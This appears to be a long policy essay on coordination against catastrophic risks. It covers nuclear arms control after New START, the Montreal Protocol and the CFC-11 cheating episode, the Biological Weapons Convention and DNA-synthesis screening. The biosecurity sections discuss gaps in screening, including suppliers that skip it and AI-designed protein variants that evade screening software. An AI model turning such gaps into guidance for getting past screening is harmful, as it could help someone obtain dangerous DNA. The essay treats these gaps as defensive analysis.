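The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down more than 80% from 1986. Most of the cuts came as the Cold War ended, so treaties deserve only part of the credit. Some of the fastest cuts involved no treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. In an assurance game, a visible first move should lead the other side to reciprocate in this way. But neither side could check what the other had done, and outsiders still know little about Russia's short-range weapons.

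New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. Its main strength was verification. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged thousands of notifications about where their missiles were. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, although it said it would keep to the limits.

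The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those talks seem to have gone badly. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, "How America's 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026). A source told the paper there was no dialogue at all. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiating a replacement would take a long time and should already have begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*,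 2026).

On November 19, 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a line Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and did not commit to limiting weapons. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

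China's signature is still of some interest because China has long refused to join formal nuclear talks, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. It had around 600 warheads in 2025, compared with roughly 4,000 in each of the American and Russian military stockpiles. Limits are also harder to design for three countries than for two. If each wanted to match the other two combined, no set of numbers would satisfy them all.

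A first strike is still unattractive, because each country's submarines are as hard to find as they were before the treaty expired. The more immediate loss is information about how many warheads are on each side's missiles. New START's inspectors could check this on site, but satellites can only see the silos. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, and many of them could carry more. Both countries have spare warheads. Each government now has to guess whether the other has started loading them, and military planners tend to assume the worst when they are uncertain.

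## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

Arms control depends on a few governments that fear one another, whereas the damage to the ozone layer came from hundreds of millions of people who owned refrigerators or used spray cans, each unintentionally doing a tiny amount of harm. It was a real example of what Bostrom calls a Type-2b problem, though much milder than his "worse global warming". The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that addressed it, is the clearest success of coordination against this kind of harm. Every country has joined, and they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

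### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which American chemists developed as refrigerants in the late 1920s, seemed unusually safe because they don't burn, aren't very poisonous and hardly react with anything. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam and solvents for cleaning circuit boards.

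Because CFCs are so unreactive, almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light knocks off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

**Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂**
**ClO + O → Cl + O₂**

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before something else binds it. A related cycle runs much faster over Antarctica. A ring of winds there, called the polar vortex, traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration [NOAA], 2026). Reactions on the cloud particles help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone.

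The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. But when diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, scientists still disagreed about the cause of this "hole". Some blamed natural changes in the winds, and the research flights that would implicate chlorine were still under way. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the hole had played no part in the talks, which relied on models predicting a slow worldwide loss. The governments acted on a well-supported theory some months before scientists had the best evidence for it.

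### What the treaty required

The original treaty was fairly modest. Richer countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, while poorer countries had ten more years. These cuts would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs last for decades and chlorine would have kept building up.

The treaty was effective because governments could tighten it easily. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority can then speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list. The new schedule binds every member without ratification, including those that voted against it, though adding a new chemical does require ratification. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline to 1996. In practice the members have decided by consensus, but a country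 that holds out knows it could be outvoted. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has no similar procedure for overriding a country that holds out.

The members also created a fund in 1990 to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China and India had been unwilling to join without one, and joined in 1991 and 1992. In November 2026, the members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, nearly half of which was left over from earlier years.

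Finally, the treaty limited trade with countries that stayed out. Members could not trade CFCs with them or import refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from them.

### How trade limits tip countries into joining

Scott Barrett, the economist who found that states coordinate more easily than they enforce, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade limits changed the countries' incentives completely. Suppose that joining costs a country 4 units. If others repair the ozone layer, the country benefits whether or not it has joined, so without trade limits it saves 4 by staying out. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Now suppose that trade limits make staying out cost 10 units times *m*, the share of the country's trade that is with members:

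| Share of trade with members (*m*) | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4 | Stay out |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | Stay out |
| 40% | 4 | 4 | No difference |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | Join |
| 100% | 10 | 4 | Join |

Beyond 40%, each new member makes joining more attractive to the countries still outside. Suppose ten countries trade equally with one another. If four have joined, each member does a third of its trade with the other three, so it would lose only 3.3 by leaving and save 4. With five members, each would lose 4.4 by leaving, more than the 4 it would save, so all five stay. Each outsider now does five-ninths of its trade with members and would lose about 5.6 by staying out, so the other five join too.

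The trade limits thus turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which both "nobody joins" and "everybody joins" are stable. The first few countries to join could get stuck below the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol avoided this risk by taking effect only once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it.

Joining costs some countries more than others. If it costs a poor country 12 units, that country will stay out even when all the others have joined, because staying out never costs more than 10. A payment of slightly more than 2 is then enough to bring it in, whereas without trade limits the payment would have to exceed 12. The trade limits therefore made it cheaper to buy the cooperation of poorer countries.

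A threat to stop trading works only if others believe it, and they may doubt it because trade limits also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett thinks this threat was believable because members had a reason to carry it out. If they kept importing, CFC production could move to countries outside the treaty. Their own manufacturers also wanted protection from cheaper competitors. The evidence that the limits drew countries in is only suggestive, since almost every country joined and members rarely had to act on the threat. The usual example is South Korea, which had been expanding its CFC production but joined in 1992, when its exports were at risk.

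### The CFC-11 episode

Trade limits give countries a reason to join, but a member can still cheat, or fail to notice that its companies are cheating. This happened with CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Countries reported almost no production after 2010, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly as the gas leaked out of old buildings and refrigerators.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. A widening difference in concentration between the two hemispheres pointed to a source in the north, and other pollutants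 that reached Hawaii along with the CFC-11 pointed to eastern Asia.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used CFC-11 readings from monitoring stations on two islands, one South Korean and one Japanese. The readings jump when the wind brings polluted air, and weather models can trace where that air has been. The team combined many such readings to map the emissions. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternative.

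Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues found in a second paper (2021) that the global total dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly the average for 2008–2012. Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) found that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below the annual level in 2014–2017.

After scientists exposed the cheating in 2018, China stepped up inspections without any formal penalty from the other members. But Park and colleagues found that emissions of two related chemicals, one of them the raw material for CFC-11, began to fall a year or two before emissions of CFC-11 itself. This suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017–2018, so publicity may have completed the decline rather than started it. Up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 may also remain in eastern China, probably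 mostly in foam that will leak for decades. Even so, the team judged that the world had avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

Verification was much easier here than in arms control, because scientists in South Korea and Japan could detect a violation in China without permission to enter a factory. But they could do this only because their monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world have no station close enough, which is one reason nobody has fully explained the rest of the 2012–2018 rise. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed adding stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. The gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, is also unexplained.

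### Why the ozone problem was easier than climate change

The United States stood to benefit greatly from protecting the ozone layer, even if it acted alone. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. These estimates included benefits far into the future, but even a tenth of the gain from acting alone would have exceeded the cost. Barrett's tipping argument therefore probably explains the participation of later, smaller members better than that of the United States, which pushed hardest for the treaty.

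It also helped that only a couple of dozen companies made nearly all the CFCs that billions of people used. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply, and CFCs were only around 2% of its business. Governments could limit production at a few factories instead of supervising everyone who owned a refrigerator. For most uses, substitutes already existed or seemed to be a few years away.

Climate agreements have had none of these advantages to the same degree. Almost every industry burns fossil fuels, and far more companies and governments depend on selling them. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Clean energy has since become much cheaper and many economists have raised their estimates of climate damage, but the earlier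 estimate helps explain why the United States never ratified Kyoto. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them, and the United States has left twice.

Trade limits would be harder to use for carbon dioxide, because nearly everything a country exports involves some emissions. Refusing to buy any of those goods would be very expensive, so fewer governments would believe a threat to do it. The European Union has begun a narrower measure, a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods.

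### The ozone layer's recovery

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, helps produce a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment found that if policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Cassella's *NASA Confirms* (2026) puts the Antarctic recovery slightly later, in the 2070s. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

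A single year is very weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. It covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000.

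The treaty's exemption for feedstocks, which are chemicals that manufacturers use up in making other chemicals, could slow the ozone layer's recovery. The negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% of this material would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, the paper projects that 3.6% will escape over 2024–2100, enough to delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years unless governments act. The treaty's members postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). A 6-to-11-year delay in recovery would be disappointing, but it is small compared with what the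 treaty prevented. In a 2009 simulation by Newman and colleagues, CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

### The treaty or the substitutes?

That simulation exaggerates the treaty's effect, because some countries would have cut CFCs anyway. But cuts by one country would mostly have delayed the damage. The Environmental Protection Agency projected that if the United States acted alone, the world would still lose 49% of its ozone by 2100, compared with 50% if nobody acted.

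A more serious challenge is that chemists, rather than the treaty, may deserve the credit. A refrigerator without chlorine cannot harm the ozone layer, whoever owns it, so replacing the chemicals is a technical fix much like hardening. If good substitutes were coming anyway, the treaty only formalized a change that industry was about to make.

The history mostly contradicts this. DuPont stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and started again in 1986, when it looked likely. Substitutes cost more than CFCs for many uses, so a company that switched early would have lost customers to one that didn't. The economist Eugénie Dugoua found that patents and scientific articles about CFC substitutes increased sharply after 1987 compared with those about similar chemicals. The CFC-11 episode is further evidence, since Chinese companies went back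 to the banned chemical long after a substitute was on the market.

The treaty's members also had to deal with the substitutes' side effects. Companies first replaced many CFCs with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with HFCs, which do none. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment to cut them too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023, and almost all countries have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Market forces alone would have given companies little reason to switch away from HFCs.

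The treaty probably deserves most of the credit for the timing and worldwide reach of the change, but it could not have done nearly as well without substitutes. Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, gives some idea of what would have happened without them. Richer countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but strawberry growers in California had no equally good replacement, so the treaty's members granted the United States exemptions for another decade or so. They still allow methyl bromide for fumigating traded goods.

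## Biological weapons: the treaty and the screening of DNA orders

Scientists traced illegal CFC-11 by analyzing air that had blown across the sea from China, but biological weapons programs leave no such trace unless something goes wrong. The treaty that bans them has no inspectors, yet almost every country has joined it. A treaty between states barely affects individuals. The main new safeguard against them is a technical one, in which companies that make DNA to order check who their customers are and what they are ordering.

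### What the treaty bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring them, or helping anyone else to do so. It has 189 members, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Members must also prevent people on their territory from making such weapons.

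The ban depends on purpose. It covers germs and toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful use, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs. This wording also covers pathogens that nobody has invented yet, but an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory intends. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, but they can at least count kilograms of plutonium. Counting is much less useful in biology because a country could destroy all but one vial of its stock and grow the rest back.

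A 1969 British draft of the treaty included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Neither superpower wanted inspections, according to *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky 1991). The Soviet Union preferred to rely on each country's own intelligence. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return, and his government expected negotiations over inspections to be slow and difficult.

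Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons made sense even if no other country did the same. The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads and gained little from a second kind of weapon of mass destruction, but it had a lot to lose if poorer countries acquired a cheap one. Similarly, it would have benefited from acting alone to protect the ozone layer.

Under the treaty, a member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation, including an investigation of itself.

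### The Soviet program

At the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program. By Leitenberg's account, the program grew to 40 to 50 research and production sites, many of them run by a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Seven or eight standby factories could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The delivery systems could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China.

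The documents that would explain this decision are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, relies largely on interviews with former weapons scientists, who lacked the clearance to know what the leadership was thinking. Most of them gave the main credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and well-connected biochemist. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades in favor of Trofim Lysenko's crank theories, and Soviet biology was far behind. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine. The military was worried for its own reasons: it thought the balance of power favored the United States, and it had fought border skirmishes with China in 1969.

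The American renunciation was the kind of visible first move that can settle an assurance game, but perhaps Soviet leaders did not believe it. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army gave them some reason for doubt by using a double agent to tell Moscow that the American program was secretly continuing. The National Security Council learned of this only in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg calls the scheme "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes from his interviews that it made no difference.

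He may be right. Soviet intelligence never found an American program in the following two decades, yet the Soviet program continued. Its scientists and generals seem to have wanted it for their own reasons, so inspections in the United States would probably not have ended it. Inspections in the Soviet Union would at least have made the program much harder to hide.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory called Compound 19. Such a leak would have been evidence of a possible treaty violation, but the Americans had no right to inspect the site.

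The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson spent years asking to investigate. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States to present the official version, and Meselson and several colleagues thought it plausible but wanted more evidence. They reached the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and learned that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed events without those records. They used a government list of the dead, drawn up to compensate families, along with gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. When they mapped where the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April, about nine in ten were in a narrow strip that ran 4 kilometers from Compound 19 to the edge of the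 city.

Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military reserve classes at a base inside it, starting on Monday, April 2. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Farther along the same line, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, one of them 50 kilometers from the laboratory.

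This is strong evidence that the contaminated-meat story cannot easily explain. As with CFC-11, investigators used the wind to trace the source. But the proof took 15 years and required access to the city, which the treaty did not provide.

### From secret visits to failed talks

In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to report each year on some of their laboratories and any unusual outbreaks. Nearly 40 countries had done so by 1991, according to Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky. The Soviet Union declared 12 high-containment laboratories and even listed a military unit in Sverdlovsk, but it did not mention making weapons.

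The director of a Soviet weapons laboratory fled to Britain in October 1989 and revealed much more. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Moscow as many as 15 times. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program and denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to open the military sites to visitors, but talks on how to do this had broken down by 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three military laboratories were still closed to visitors.

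The United States and the European Union paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and gained access to them in the process. The payments resembled the Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries. They worked better than complaints, although they may have worked only because the Russian economy was collapsing and the scientists needed salaries.

From 1995 the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected cheating. In July 2001 over 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part supported the chairman's draft as the basis for a deal, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims). The United States rejected it on July 25. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the draft would not make cheating easier to detect and would put defense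 and business secrets at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Rissanen (2001) reported in *United States Rejects Protocol* that Washington had also rejected any further work on such an agreement. The talks then collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). They might have failed anyway, because several other countries were refusing to agree to a text until their own demands were met.

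Mahley's first objection is a serious one. Suppose that 4 of 189 members have secret programs, and that a year of visits has a 30% chance of exposing each of them but also a 5% chance of casting suspicion on each innocent country. On average, the visits would expose about one cheater and wrongly implicate about nine other countries. A clean report on a country would lower the chance that it was cheating only from about 2.1% to 1.6%.

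But a government thinking of cheating would see the same figures differently. A 30% chance of exposure each year becomes an 83% chance within five years. The real figure would be lower, because a site that fools inspectors once will probably fool them again. Supporters of the protocol mainly wanted to make governments less sure that they could keep a program hidden, and inspections don't have to be very reliable to do that. The draft was probably better than nothing, provided that other countries treated inspectors' findings as a reason to ask questions and not as conclusive.

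### The current negotiations

In 2022 the members put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's December 2025 session ended without an agreed report (CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). By August 2026 about 93.5% of the text was agreed or close to it, with five working days of negotiation left. A senior Italian diplomat warned that the process could implode without a deal (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

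In one of the main disputes, some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse dangerous exports (NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026, with a message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who complained that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

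Even a successful session would not create inspections. The draft would set up bodies to review new science and promote cooperation, but on verification it mostly sets the topics for later discussions. The members would consider its recommendations at a conference in 2027.

American policy may have changed. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the treaty's members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post on the same speech, was less hopeful after more than two decades of American opposition. AI could help analysts search trade records and scientific papers for signs of a hidden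 program, but it would not give anyone access to a closed military laboratory.

### What a ban achieves without verification

No government today openly claims a right to have biological weapons. This makes the weapons less useful, because a country can't deter its enemies with something it denies having. It also can't openly train its army to use them, and any scientist involved may defect. The treaty gave Britain and the United States grounds to demand that the Soviet program end, and it requires members to act against private weapon-makers.

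But countries may have avoided these weapons for other reasons. The United States gave up its own before the treaty existed. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky point out that even a large program leaves serious doubts about how a biological weapon will perform. Several countries have also ignored the ban. South Africa ran a secret program in the 1980s while it was a party to the treaty, and the US government has said in recent years it believes Russia and North Korea have programs now.

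As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ban probably has the most effect on countries that would want the weapons mainly if their neighbors had them, though it reassures them less because it has no inspections. An unverified promise does very little to stop a government that wants the weapons whatever others do.

The treaty achieves even less against individuals. In the fall of 2001, a few months after the protocol talks collapsed, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. A later panel of the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this.

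### How suppliers check DNA orders

Biologists no longer need a sample of an organism to work with its genes. They can send a sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Nearly all these orders are for harmless work. But in 2002 American researchers announced that they had made infectious poliovirus using DNA they had ordered, and in 2006 a Guardian journalist had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

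The supplier is a good place to intervene because it turns a design on a computer into a physical object. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and others, calls DNA synthesis a "key choke point." A careful supplier makes two checks:

- **The customer.** Staff confirm the buyer's identity, find out whether the buyer works for a real institution, and consider whether that institution has a plausible use for the order.
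- **The sequence.** Software compares the order with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a biologist takes a closer look, because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives.

If the ordered DNA matches a worrying sequence, the supplier asks the customer to explain the order, and may refuse it or contact the authorities. Checking the sequence and checking the customer each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. For example, a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a gene that no supplier should send to a stranger.

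Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure for both checks. The consortium has since grown and says its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Membership is voluntary.

### Why one careless supplier matters

The 80% figure offers limited reassurance because it describes where ordinary customers shop, and somebody planning an attack would look for a supplier in the other 20%. Many suppliers outside the consortium also screen, but DNA screening is a weakest-link problem, because if the attacker can find one supplier that does not screen, the others' care makes little difference.

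Screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. They pay for software and for biologists to review the matches, and they lose customers who don't want to answer questions or wait. As DNA gets cheaper, the cost of screening takes up a larger share of the price.

One remedy is to make screening cheap for everyone. IBBIS, a nonprofit founded in Geneva in 2024, offers free screening software, which works much like paying the careless laboratory in the earlier example to take care.

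Suppliers could also tell one another about refused orders. Suppose each supplier independently misses 3% of dangerous orders and a determined buyer tries ten of them. The chance that at least one fills the order is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If the first refusal reached all the other suppliers, the chance would stay at about 3%. But sharing this information could expose customers' trade secrets or get an innocent scientist blacklisted.

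With the FBI's approval, MIT researchers tested 38 suppliers by ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of the suppliers sent the DNA. The results became public in 2024. The pieces were legal to sell, but the test suggests that voluntary screening was much weaker than it was meant to be.

### The rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The US government published voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010 and updated it in 2023. In 2024 the White House issued a framework directing federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. Suppliers were to check sequences of 200 or more DNA letters at first, and of 50 or more from October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His administration's AI Action Plan of July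 2025 again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024, covering sequences of 50 letters or more. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty for companies selling synthetic DNA in the European Union. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it can take effect.

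The American approach works like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, by taking business away from suppliers that don't screen. Suppose a supplier earns a profit of 10 cents on each dollar of sales, and screening would cost 2 of those cents. It earns more by screening if over 20% of its sales are to customers who insist on it. But a supplier abroad that sells nothing to American universities has no such incentive, nor does one whose customers prefer to avoid questions. A legal duty to screen, like the European one, would cover every company that sells in the market it governs, but not companies that sell only elsewhere.

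### A gap in the screening software

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft scientists, found that thousands of AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could get through the software that suppliers use to screen DNA orders. The weakest program they tested flagged only about a quarter of the variants.

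Before publishing this, they told suppliers and the makers of screening software in private, and worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test the programs and write patches, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's website. After the patches, the programs flagged about 72% of the variants on average. They caught 97% of the most dangerous ones, the trade publication GlobalSpec reported. The paper then appeared in *Science*, and researchers who want the sensitive data have to apply to IBBIS.

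The patched software still misses 3% of the most dangerous variants, but nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would work. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought predicting dangerous proteins that don't yet exist would be harder, because the software looks mainly for known ones.

The patch is a clear case of hardening, unlike scientists' voluntary halts to research, but it needed cooperation at nearly every stage. Any team member could have revealed the weakness early, which is the situation that produces the unilateralist's curse. Competing companies had to test their products on the same sequences and show outsiders the results, and suppliers then had to install the update.

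A patch is also useless at a supplier that doesn't screen. The table below gives the chance that a dangerous order gets through if the buyer picks a supplier at random, using made-up figures:

| Suppliers that don't screen | Software misses 30% | Software misses 3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3% |
| 10% | 37% | about 13% |
| 20% | 44% | about 22% |

The better software cuts the danger tenfold if every supplier screens, but only halves it if a fifth of them don't. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen will succeed however good the software is. Once the software is fairly good, getting the remaining suppliers to screen therefore seems more useful than improving the software further.

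### How close is an easy biological weapon?

Screening matters more if ordinary people could do something terrible with the DNA they receive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that provides the best evidence on whether biology is close to Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them to work in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants got goals, equipment and supplies but no instructions. Their tasks were modeled on the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but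 used a harmless virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed the core tasks** | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| **What forecasters had expected** | 12% | 27% |
| **Succeeded at growing cells** | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference in completing the core tasks was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference for any single task in the main analysis. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any AI model did.

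The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. So AI probably helped a little, and the trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

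The trial also shows that the work was hard in 2025, even for people with a fully equipped laboratory. Nine of the 153 participants, or about 6%, completed the core tasks. If the apocalyptic residual numbered 8,000 people, as in Bostrom's illustration, the same share would be about 470 people. But they would also need to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and combine the steps into one project, none of which the trial tested. The organizers gave participants harmless DNA fragments, whereas a real attacker would need the DNA of a dangerous pathogen, which screening is meant to make harder to get.

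The trial doesn't show how much later models would help. Mid-2025 models often made mistakes when participants asked them which DNA fragments and chemicals to use, and models have improved greatly since. People have also had more practice with them. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have commented on photographs of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

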